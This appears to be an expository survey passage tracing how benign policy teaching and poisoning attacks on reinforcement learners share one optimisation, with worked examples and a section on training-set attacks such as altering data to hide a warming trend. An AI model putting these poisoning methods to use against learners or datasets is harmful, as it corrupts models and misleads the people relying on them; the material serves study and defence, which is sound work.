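# From Policy Teaching to Environment Poisoning: How Incentive Design and Attacks on Reinforcement Learners Came to Share One Problem

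## Rewards, policies and what makes a policy optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and learns which behaviour earns the most reward over time. Whoever controls the rewards can therefore steer the behaviour, and a teacher and an attacker can use the same calculation to find a small change in rewards that is enough to do so. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) asked how a benign outsider, the principal, can offer an agent limited extra rewards so that the agent chooses to do what the principal wants. They called this problem policy teaching. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who alters the rewards in a learner's training data so that the learner adopts a policy of the attacker's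 choosing. Comparing the two papers requires the mathematics they share, most of which dates from 1999 and 2000.

### The decision process and its vocabulary

Both papers model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities P and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent receives reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action to each state.

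The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts at γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V(s) of a policy is the discounted total the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy from then on. The two are linked:

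Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′, and V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).

A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the action the policy prescribes there.

Ma and colleagues illustrate their attack in an environment small enough to work out by hand, which this report also uses as its running example. It has two states, A and B. In either state the agent can "stay", for a reward of 1, or "move" to the other state, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is always to stay, which has a value of 10 from either state. Moving once and then staying forever gives a reward of 0 now and a value of 10 from the next step, so the Q-value of moving is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

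Some later research uses the average-reward criterion, under which the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step, the limit of 1/N times the expected sum of the first N rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, chose this criterion because it suits cyclical tasks with no end point, such as inventory management and scheduling. A finite delay does not lower this average. An agent that moves once and then stays forever averages 1 per step, the same as an agent that stays from the start. With discounting, the first agent's total is 9 and the second's is 10. Rakhsha and colleagues also assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under every policy the agent spends some fraction of its time in every state, so the average does not depend on where it began. The two-state environment is not ergodic, since an agent that always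 stays in A never sees B, so the arithmetic below uses discounting.

### The rewards that make a given policy optimal

Normally the rewards are given and the agent looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell instead took the policy as given and characterised all the rewards under which it is optimal. They wanted to infer from the behaviour of an expert or an animal what reward it is pursuing.

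The reversed problem is the easier one. An agent in search of its best policy has to take a maximum over actions in every state, and a maximum is not a linear operation. With the policy held fixed, no maximum remains. V becomes a weighted sum of the rewards that lie along the policy's path, Q does too, and the requirement

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every other action a

turns into a list of linear inequalities in the rewards. Software can minimise a cost subject to linear inequalities quickly and exactly, and both the teacher's and the attacker's calculations depend on this.

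Zhang and Parkes restate Ng and Russell's theorem for rewards that depend on the state alone:

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the list of state rewards, Pπ the table of transition probabilities under the policy, Pₐ the table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I the identity matrix. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the list of values V. The formula therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one action a leads to. Immediate rewards cancel because, in this version, every action in a state gives the same reward.

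The two-state environment needs rewards on actions, and there the inequalities look like this (the arithmetic is this text's own). Suppose the policy is "always move". An agent in A that stays once collects the reward for staying and postpones everything else by one step, which costs it (1 − γ)V(A). Since the policy alternates between the two states, (1 − γ)V(A) is a weighted average of the two rewards for moving, with weight 10/19 on the one in A and 9/19 on the one in B. "Always move" is thus optimal exactly when

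(10/19) R(A, move) + (9/19) R(B, move) ≥ R(A, stay)

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Both conditions are linear in the four rewards. A higher reward for moving out of B also makes the agent readier to move out of A, because the policy will soon bring it to B.

Rewards on states alone could never produce "always move" in this environment, because each state would have to be more valuable than the other by enough to make up for the reward of 1 the agent earns for staying.

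To show that a policy is optimal, it is enough to compare it with the policies that differ from it in one state. Rakhsha and colleagues, who call these policies "neighbours", prove this for average reward. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size of the larger problems that Zhang and Parkes could solve, requires 80 such comparisons, whereas comparing the policy with every other policy would require about 95 trillion.

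Many different rewards satisfy the inequalities. Multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution, and a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a central difficulty, and researchers still have to deal with it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. The solutions then form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Having many solutions helps a principal or an attacker, who can look for the one nearest to the rewards already in place.

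### The margin

The nearest point usually lies on the edge of the region, where the desired action and some other action have equal Q-values. An agent that faces such a tie may pick the wrong one. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show for tasks of fixed length that strict inequalities remove the danger, because they leave the policy as the only optimal one. Zhang and Parkes had already dealt with ties by adding a small constant ε > 0 and requiring

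Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

This ε is the margin. Ma and colleagues have a second reason for imposing the same condition, which is that a strict inequality would leave the attacker with no smallest change that works. If any total change above 1 is enough, then 1.1 works, 1.01 works and is smaller, and so on. The margin makes the set of allowed changes include its boundary, so a minimum exists. It also excludes some changes that would achieve the goal by less than ε, so the solution can be a larger change than the goal requires.

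The size of a margin means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap between Q-values ten times larger but leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

Rakhsha and colleagues instead apply ε to a policy's score, which is its average reward per step. They require the target policy's score to exceed every other policy's by at least ε. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), defines a matching score for discounted rewards. With these scores, a gap in Q-values at a state counts in proportion to the time the deviating policy spends there. A margin on scores is closely related to a margin on Q-values, but a given value of ε does not set the same requirement in both.

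### Potential-based shaping

People who design rewards had been adding extra ones long before anyone spoke of policy teaching, usually to help a learner that would otherwise wander for a long time before it reached its goal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the risk: with arbitrary extra rewards the learner can end up with a policy that is optimal for the extras and poor for the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the risk. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the reward

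F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so these additions sum to −Φ(s), where s is the starting state. This lowers the value of every action available in s by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

Ma and colleagues tried this on the two-state environment, using the optimal value of 10 as the potential of both states. This adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for each transition, so the reward becomes 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The Q-values also become 0 and −1, and staying is still better by 1. The learner started with Q-values of zero and reached the right ones in a single round of updating. Wiewiora's equivalence explains the speed-up. Shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner, an agent that learns Q-values from experience, as adding the potential to its initial Q-values, and here the potential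 was already the optimal value.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. With that knowledge, many more changes can be shown to preserve it. In the two-state environment, for example, adding 0.5 to the reward for moving is not shaping, but staying is still optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which are the changes a policy teacher wants to avoid.

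A result of Lindner and colleagues shows where such a change has to act. They describe every reward that makes a policy optimal as the sum of a shaping term and a penalty on the actions the policy avoids. They prove this for tasks of fixed length; carried over to discounted rewards it reads

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state and C(s, a) is zero for the prescribed action and at least zero for all others. The terms in V amount to shaping with potential −V and have no influence on what the agent does. Its choice depends entirely on C. In the two-state environment C puts a penalty of 1 on moving. To make "always move" the winner by ε, a principal or an attacker has to remove that penalty and put one of at least ε on staying.

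### The running example and its cost

Suppose the target policy is "always move". In both states, the reward for moving rises from 0 to x, and the reward for staying falls from 1 to 1 − y. The derivation that follows is again this report's own.

An agent that always moves now earns x at every step, so V = x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x in both states, and Q(move) is also 10x. If it stays once and then resumes moving, it gets

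Q(stay) = 1 − y + 0.9 × 10x = 1 − y + 9x.

Subtracting gives Q(move) − Q(stay) = x + y − 1. The target policy therefore wins by ε exactly when

**x + y ≥ 1 + ε.**

The 1 is the advantage that staying had at the outset, and ε is the advantage that moving must have at the end. The discount factor has dropped out because both states pay alike. Shaping with the same potential in both states moves all four rewards up or down together, which makes x + y = 0 and gets no nearer to the target. (With the margin of Rakhsha and colleagues, discounted rewards and an equal chance of starting in A or B, the requirement would be x + y ≥ 1 + ε/0.95.)

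The inequality fixes the sum of x and y and leaves the split open. To prefer one split to another, someone has to say what a change costs, and the attack papers do so with a norm, a single number for the size of a list of changes. If d₁, d₂, … are the changes to the individual rewards, the three norms in common use are:

- the ℓ1 norm, |d₁| + |d₂| + …, the total amount of change;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(d₁² + d₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance, in which one large change weighs more than several small ones with the same total;
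- the ℓ∞ norm, max(|d₁|, |d₂|, …), the largest single change.

The two-state environment has four rewards, which change by x, x, y and y in absolute size. With ε = 0.5, x + y must be at least 1.5. Changing only the rewards for moving (x = 1.5, y = 0) gives a total change of 3 in the ℓ1 norm, about 2.12 in ℓ2 and 1.5 in ℓ∞. An even split (x = y = 0.75) gives 3, 1.5 and 0.75, so it is the same size in ℓ1 but smaller in the other two norms. Rakhsha and colleagues consider ℓ∞ the most suitable norm when the agent plans in an environment that has already been changed, and ℓ1 the most relevant when the agent learns as it acts and the changes add up over time.

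All three norms give equal weight to a bonus and a deduction of the same size, and they count changes to rewards that the agent will never collect. A principal who pays bonuses out of a limited budget has reason to distinguish bonuses from deductions and to disregard changes to rewards that are never collected. The principal and the attackers in the following sections must all satisfy x + y ≥ 1 + ε, but they choose different values of x and y.

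## 2008–2012: Policy teaching and environment design by a benign principal

Zhang and Parkes modelled policy teaching on cases where one party wants to influence another's behaviour but cannot command it. A teacher can use gold stars to encourage a student to study more carefully, parents can offer their child extra television time for walking straight home from school, and a shop can offer visitors a discount to encourage them to buy something. The principal, whom Zhang and Parkes call the "interested party", observes the agent's behaviour over time and attaches extra rewards to parts of its environment, but leaves the agent free to respond as it likes.

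### What the principal may offer

Zhang and Parkes describe the offer by an incentive function Δ, which adds a reward Δ(s) to each state s. An agent with rewards R then plans as if its rewards were R + Δ. They call an incentive admissible if it respects two limits:

- No punishments: Δ(s) lies between zero and a fixed maximum in every state.
- Limited spending: the incentives the agent can expect to collect from the start state onwards, after discounting, add up to no more than a budget Dmax.

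The spending limit applies to the incentives the agent collects under the policy they induce. A prize in a state the agent never enters costs the principal nothing, so the same Δ can be within the budget for one policy and over it for another. Because punishments are banned, no reward falls, and the agent can always keep its old policy and earn at least what it earned before. An offer therefore never leaves the agent worse off by its own measure.

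The model assumes that the agent computes its best policy exactly and takes each offer at face value, without considering how its response will affect later offers. Zhang and Parkes call such an agent myopically rational. In a workshop paper from the same month, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), they admit that real agents will rarely plan perfectly, keep the same preferences throughout and ignore the effect on future offers. They expect no major problems if an agent departs only slightly from these assumptions.

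### Inducing one given policy

The workshop paper deals with a principal who has a single target policy in mind. If the principal also knows the agent's rewards, the cheapest incentive is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which both the cost and the conditions are linear:

minimise V_Δ(start), subject to (Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε for every action a other than the target's,

together with the two limits on admissible incentives. V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted spending. The inequalities are those of Ng and Russell, with R + Δ in place of R and the margin ε on the right. With the policy fixed, the spending is linear in the incentives too. Standard software either returns the cheapest incentive or establishes that none exists within the budget.

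As noted earlier, rewards on states alone cannot produce "always move" in the two-state environment, where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. The proof takes two inequalities. Let V(A) and V(B) be the values of always moving, incentives included. The incentive in A cancels, because the agent collects it whether it stays or moves. Moving out of A beats staying there by ε only if

0.9 V(B) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(A) + ε,

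and moving out of B beats staying only if

0.9 V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(B) + ε.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2 + 2ε, which is false for every positive ε. Neither a larger budget nor permission to punish would help.

Zhang and Parkes acknowledged this limitation in a footnote, with a similar example. If rewards depend only on the state, an agent will choose to stay in both of two states only if the two are equally valuable. It is then indifferent between staying and moving, so "always stay" can tie with other policies but never beat them. They added that the problem disappears if rewards can also depend on the action, because a principal can then reward exactly the actions the policy prescribes. They said their methods extend easily to this case.

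With incentives on actions, the running example has a solution. Let the margin be ε = 1. Punishments are banned, so the principal cannot lower the reward for staying, and y = 0. The requirement x + y ≥ 1 + ε then means that the bonus for moving, x, must be at least 2. The agent collects this bonus at every step, so the minimum discounted payment is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

Paying unequal bonuses in the two states cannot reduce this total. An agent in A that stays once and then resumes moving gets 1 + 0.9 V(A), and V(A) exceeds that by the required margin of 1 only if V(A) is at least 20. Moving has no reward of its own, so the principal must pay all of V(A). Of the 20, 10 replace what the agent would have earned by staying, and the other 10 provide the margin. With ε = 0.5 the total would be 15, so a principal with a budget of 15 could teach "always move" with a margin of 0.5 but not with a margin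 of 1.

Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, extended the linear program to several agents who share an environment but do not interact, such as the visitors to a website. The principal cannot tailor the offer to each agent, because any change to the site applies to everyone. The agents' rewards differ, but the matrices in the inequalities depend only on the transition probabilities and the target policy. The agents' inequalities therefore differ only in the numbers on the right-hand side. Only the strictest version of each inequality needs to be kept, so the linear program does not grow with the number of agents.

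Agents who need only a small incentive still receive the larger one that others require. If a second agent in the two-state environment earned 3 for staying, the bonus at ε = 1 would have to be 4, and the original agent would receive it too. Sometimes no admissible incentive works for every agent. In that case, Dufton and Larson propose finding the largest group that one incentive can teach, or accepting policies that resemble the target, for example in the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

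### Choosing the policy with the most value

A teacher may approve of many ways of studying without knowing in advance which of them the available gold stars can induce. In the main 2008 paper, Zhang and Parkes therefore give the principal its own reward function G instead of a fixed target. The principal looks for the admissible incentive whose induced policy has the highest value under G. This change turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one, so a method that solved every instance quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

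One member of that family is the knapsack problem, which Zhang and Parkes use in their proof. Given n items, each with a weight c and a value v, the problem is to choose the most valuable set that fits in a bag with capacity C. Whether an item is worth packing generally depends on what else goes in the bag. Suppose the bag holds 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 each and are worth 7 each. The heaviest item has the most value for its weight, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others. Packing the other two instead gives a total value of 14 rather than 9.

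The proof turns any knapsack problem into a policy-teaching problem. The agent goes through the n items in order and chooses whether to take each one. Taking item i leads to a state where the agent's reward is −cᵢ, the negative of the item's weight, and the principal's reward is the item's value vᵢ. Leaving it leads to a state where both get zero. (The amounts at step i are also multiplied by γ⁻ⁱ to cancel the discounting.) Without incentives the agent takes nothing, so the principal must offer it cᵢ to take item i. If the principal has a budget of C, the best set of items to offer incentives for is also the best load for a knapsack with capacity C. The environment has only 2n + 2 states, so the conversion is quick, and a fast method for solving every policy-teaching problem would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

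Each candidate policy is still easy to check with the linear program above. The difficulty comes from the number of candidates, which doubles with each additional item. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem is also NP-hard when the principal subtracts the cost of the incentives from its own value. They leave open whether it is still NP-hard when the principal subtracts this cost but has no budget limit. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) returns to a designer with more than one acceptable policy, but it uses "admissible" to describe the policies, not the incentives.

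To solve problems of moderate size, Zhang and Parkes wrote a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The principal no longer knows which action the agent will choose in each state, so they introduce a variable X(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 if it does not. Exactly one action per state gets a 1. For every state and action they then require

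V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)),

where M is a constant larger than any possible gap between the values. If X(s, a) = 1, the term with M vanishes and the two conditions together give V(s) = Q(s, a), so a is an action with the highest Q-value. If X(s, a) = 0, the right-hand side of the second condition is so large that it excludes nothing.

The program uses similar conditions to compute the principal's value and the spending under the same policy. Without them, the principal's value in a state would be a sum of products X(s, a) · Q_G(s, a), where Q_G is the Q-value under the principal's rewards G. Both factors are unknown, so these products would not be linear.

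The margin enters as one more condition for every state and action:

V(s) − Q(s, a) + εX(s, a) ≥ ε.

For the action the agent takes, V(s) and Q(s, a) are equal and X(s, a) is 1, so the condition reduces to ε ≥ ε, which always holds. For any other action, X(s, a) is 0, so V(s) must exceed Q(s, a) by at least ε.

The solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones. On a Pentium IV, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds, and problems with 20 states and 5 actions took between 4 and 7 minutes. Zhang and Parkes observed that the solving time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

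### Finding out what the agent wants

So far the principal has known the agent's rewards, but a parent or a shopkeeper usually does not. Zhang and Parkes did not want to rely on asking the agent, because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences and a principal who cannot dictate the agent's actions can hardly make it answer a long series of questions. Watching the agent is not enough either. Its behaviour does not reveal the scale of its rewards, so an incentive that works on one agent may be ten times too small for another that behaves identically. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a five-dollar discount on a car.

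Their remedy, active indirect elicitation, is to make offers and learn from the agent's responses. For a single target policy it proceeds as follows:

1. The principal observes the agent's current policy and lists the inequalities that make it optimal. Every reward function that satisfies them, and whose rewards do not exceed a known maximum size Rmax, is a candidate.
2. From the candidates the principal picks a guess R̂ and calculates an admissible incentive that would make an agent with rewards R̂ follow the target policy by a margin of ε.
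3. The principal makes this offer, and the agent computes its best policy for its true rewards plus the incentive.
4. If the agent now follows the target policy, the search is over. If it follows some other policy, the guess was wrong, and the new policy must be optimal for the true rewards plus the incentive. This gives the principal a further set of inequalities, which the guess fails, and the search returns to step 2.

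If no remaining candidate has an admissible incentive, the principal can conclude that no incentive within the budget would teach the policy with the required margin.

Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that the principal in the two-state environment has an ample budget. It knows that moving earns the agent nothing and that staying earns the same amount r in both states, somewhere between 0 and 1.6. The true r is 1, and the margin is 0.1. The principal guesses the middle of the range, 0.8, and adds the margin, offering 0.9 for each move. The agent stays, so r is at least 0.9. The middle of the remaining range is 1.25, so the principal next offers 1.35, and the agent moves.

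The principal has succeeded in two rounds without learning r exactly. It has also offered more than necessary: its offer has a discounted total of 13.5, while an offer of 1.1, with a discounted total of 11, would have met the margin. The procedure allows this because, when rewards are unknown, Zhang and Parkes accept any admissible incentive instead of searching for the smallest one.

The margin, which earlier served to break ties, also guarantees that the search ends. If an offer would work for R̂ by that margin, it would also work for every reward function close to R̂. A failed offer therefore rules out a small cube of candidates around R̂, and only a finite number of such cubes fit into the space of possible rewards.

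That number can be astronomically large, because it grows exponentially with the number of states |S|. Zhang and Parkes obtain a far better bound for a principal who always guesses the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining candidates. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Each failed offer therefore eliminates at least that share of the candidates, and the number of rounds is at most

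|S| · log_b(Rmax/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 and δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

With 100 states and Rmax/δ = 1,000, the bound is about 1,500 rounds, whereas a count of cubes would give 10³⁰⁰. Computing the centroid exactly is very hard, but the average of enough randomly sampled candidates works almost as well, and the principal can compute it in polynomial time. Zhang and Parkes doubted that even this would scale well in practice. They preferred the simpler rule of choosing the guess and the incentive so that all the inequalities hold with as much slack as possible. A failed offer then tends to eliminate a large region.

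They tested this rule in a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser offers a publisher incentives to arrange the links on its website in a particular way. The search took around 10 rounds on average for environments with up to 100 states. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) set out conditions under which the method converges logarithmically, meaning that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the size of the search space. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this with probability arbitrarily close to one. They tested practical versions in a simulated advertising network again, and extended the method to principals who see only part of the agent's behaviour or care about its actions in only some states.

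A principal who seeks the most valuable policy has no target to show when to stop. For this problem, Zhang and Parkes adapt the procedure so that the principal records the best policy it has induced so far and considers only guesses under which it could improve on that policy by at least a small amount κ. Each offer then either eliminates the guess or raises the record. When no remaining guess allows such an improvement, the principal's best result is within κ of the best that any admissible incentive could have achieved with the margin.

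They tested this version on the child who walks home from school. The largest elicitation problems had 16 states, and in each state the child could step in one of four directions or stay put. In their illustrated example, a four-by-four grid with a school, a park and a home, the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents dislike the park and want the child to come home. The researchers set the budget so that it was usually enough to get the child to come home after visiting the park, but seldom enough to get the child to come straight home. With the slack rule, the search averaged fewer than 7 rounds at every problem size, and the alternatives they tried averaged fewer than 15 on the larger problems. Each average covers only 10 randomly generated instances, and the "child" is a program that plans perfectly, so the experiment tests the algorithm more than it tests how children respond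 to incentives.

An agent that looks ahead could exploit the procedure. In the two-state example, it could refuse the offer of 1.35 and pretend to value staying more than it does. It would lose a little in that round but could then expect a better offer. Zhang and Parkes found that a simple teaching rule still succeeds with such an agent if the agent is patient enough and the policy is teachable within the budget. The general framework they published with Chen in 2009 suggests why. An agent that prefers any offer to none has to keep the principal from giving up, so it will eventually comply if it cares enough about future payments.

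### From rewards to environments

The framework in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, drops the requirement that the agent's problem be a Markov decision process. The agent's decision rule maps its preferences, its abilities and the environment to a decision. The principal has a set of possible changes to the environment, a condition that determines which changes are admissible, and a goal function that assigns a value to each outcome.

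In one example, the environment is a website and the agent is a visitor with certain tastes and a certain amount of free time. The principal wants the visitor to stay and contribute content, and can add, remove or move parts of the page, but only within a fixed template. Another suggestion is to influence a robot's plans by placing obstacles or changing the lighting.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent indifferent between several decisions will pick the one the principal likes least. A principal who does not know the agent's preferences can again make a change, observe the response and rule out the preferences that do not fit. The principal uses binary search to look for the best achievable outcome. It checks whether some change can reach a given level of the goal, then raises or lowers the level and checks again.

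They work out the framework in detail for an agent that minimises the cost of a set of tasks, subject to linear conditions, and a principal who can alter those costs. The definition no longer bans punishments. Each cost may change by an amount between a lower and an upper limit, and a principal who must never raise a cost is the special case in which every upper limit is zero. The goal can be to induce a given decision with the smallest total change or the smallest maximum change, measured by the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms later used to measure attacks. It can also include the agent's own welfare, if the principal is altruistic. Whether the principal is benign thus depends on the chosen goal and limits, and the solution method is the same either way.

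The same paper names a forerunner from outside sequential decision-making, Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2003 work on k-implementation. In k-implementation, an outsider influences the players of a one-shot game by promising them payments for particular choices. The outsider has unlimited credit and the players believe its promises, so in some games it gets the behaviour it wants without paying anything.

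### Changing the dynamics

From the beginning, Zhang and Parkes had listed other ways to change an environment, such as building a door where there used to be a wall. A door changes which moves are possible, which in a Markov decision process means changing the transition probabilities P. Elicitation would work much as before, they wrote, because the agent's rewards would still be the only unknown. But a suitable change could be much harder to compute. Ng and Russell's inequalities are linear in the rewards but not in P, which also appears inside the inverse matrix (I − γPπ)⁻¹.

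Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, were the first to study this kind of teaching explicitly, ten years before Rakhsha and colleagues treated changed dynamics as an attack. Their example is a child learning to ride a bicycle. Training wheels help by changing what happens when the child leans too far, and the parent raises them little by little until the child can ride without them. Watching a parent ride does not help much, and the promise of sweets makes the child try harder without making the bicycle easier to balance.

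In their model, the teacher leaves the learner's rewards alone and adjusts the transition probabilities between the steps of the learner's computation. The learner does not know that a teacher is at work and always plans as if the current dynamics will last. The teacher's cost depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

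Rabinovich and colleagues measure the divergence between what happens under the learner's current policy in the altered environment and the teacher's ideal, which is the target policy in the original environment. The divergence is zero when the two are the same. They average it over states and actions, weighted by how often the learner encounters them.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost splits into a part for the altered dynamics and a part for the learner's departure from the target policy. It is zero only when the learner follows the target policy without any changes to the environment. Changing the dynamics in states the learner seldom visits adds little to the cost. Adding a transition that was impossible in the original environment makes the cost infinite if the learner might use it, so a teacher with this cost function could make existing transitions more or less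 likely but could not give the learner new ones.

They tested the method on a simulated four-by-four grid of hilly terrain, where uphill moves often fail and downhill moves can overshoot. The learner used policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and received a reward of 1 for each move that ended in the goal cell and −1 for any other move. It found the shortest route in 4 iterations without a teacher and in 3 with a teacher who altered the dynamics to steer it in the right direction.

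The teacher then tried to make the learner take a detour along the edge of the grid. This also took 4 iterations, but the teacher's cumulative cost rose from about 2.1 to about 7.2. The average change to a transition probability was 0.058 in the first iteration and 0.036 in the last. If the final dynamics are drawn as a landscape, there is a hole in the middle of the grid, which the learner avoids because it would be hard to climb out of. The comparison with training wheels does not fit this experiment, because the detour is not the best route in the original terrain. A learner that planned afresh after the teacher removed the changes would go back to the shortest route.

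The last experiment shrinks the grid to two cells by two to show a behaviour that incentives on states cannot enforce. The teacher wants the learner to get from the lower-left cell to the goal at the lower right by going up, across and down. With incentives on states, each cell along this route has to be more valuable than the one before, or the learner would do better to stop. That makes the goal more valuable than the upper-left cell, and since the goal is also next to the lower-left cell, the learner steps directly into it. A teacher who can change the dynamics can make the direct step less attractive by making it usually fail, and Rabinovich and colleagues report that their method induced the longer route.

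Their argument that rewards alone cannot produce this change of policy covers only rewards on states. A principal with a large enough budget could pay the learner for going up from the lower-left cell, as the footnote by Zhang and Parkes already implied. Incentives can also induce some policies that changed dynamics cannot. "Always move" in the running example is one of them, because staying earns 1 at every step and moving earns 0, wherever the transitions lead.

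## 2015–2019: Machine teaching and attacks on bandits

Policy teaching dealt with agents that know their environment and plan optimally for it. A separate line of research studied programs that learn from data, where an outsider can influence the result by choosing the data. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) defined machine teaching as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model, which is the reverse of learning a model from data.

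### Teaching with chosen data

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labeled negative and the rest positive. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 randomly drawn examples. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above.

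The teacher already knows the answer but often cannot convey it directly. For example, a geologist cannot copy her classification of rocks into a student's mind, but she can choose which rocks to show the student.

The best examples depend on how the learner learns. In an invented case, a teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x with a single example. A learner that uses ordinary least squares finds the right slope from the point (1, 2). Ridge regression adds a penalty on large slopes, which pulls the estimate towards zero. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the same point gives a slope of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. To get a slope of 2, the teacher needs a point off the line, such as (1, 3). Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who can attach any label, and remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

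### From teacher to attacker

Someone who tampers with training data so that a learner adopts a chosen model is solving the lying teacher's problem. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made this connection explicit, with the attacker as the teacher and the learning program as the student. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and wrote the attack as a problem with two levels:

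choose data D to minimise R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀),

where θ̂ is the model θ that minimises the learner's own objective O(D, θ).

D₀ is the original data. R measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, and E measures how much the attacker has changed the data, since small changes are supposed to be harder to notice. The attacker controls only the altered data, D, and has to anticipate how the learner will respond, much as a principal sets incentives and leaves the planning to the agent.

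Two-level problems are NP-hard in general. Mei and Zhu simplified the problem for learners whose objective is convex, so that every local minimum is global. They replaced the learner's minimisation with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the minimum. This leaves a single-level problem, which the attacker can solve by adjusting the data in small steps. In policy teaching, Ng and Russell's inequalities replace the learner's optimisation in the same way.

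In one experiment, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that a classifier would treat alcohol as the only feature related to quality. The optimised attack reached this goal with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each data point separately.

Another experiment shows how the choice of norm changes the best attack. The data were the number of days Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them falls by 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend. The best attack changed the whole series slightly under the ℓ2 norm, but changed only the last year, by a large amount, under the ℓ1 norm.

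The rounded slope is enough to estimate the sizes of the changes. The ℓ2 attack removes about five days of ice in 1900, adds about five in 2000 and makes smaller changes in between, for a total of about 255 days. The ℓ1 attack has a smaller total, about 170 days, but that does not make it stealthy, because it adds all of them to a single year and anyone who looked at the data would notice. Mei and Zhu suggested that analysts could defend against such attacks by inspecting the extreme data points.

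### Bandits and their attackers

The multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with a single state. In each round the learner chooses one of several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, unknown to the learner. The learner has to try arms to find the best one, but it earns less on average in rounds spent on poor arms. Companies use bandit algorithms to select news articles and advertisements.

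A bandit algorithm usually learns online, meaning while it acts. The standard measure of its performance is regret, the expected reward it loses over T rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. Good algorithms keep regret proportional to log T, so a run of a million rounds has only about twice the regret of a run of a thousand.

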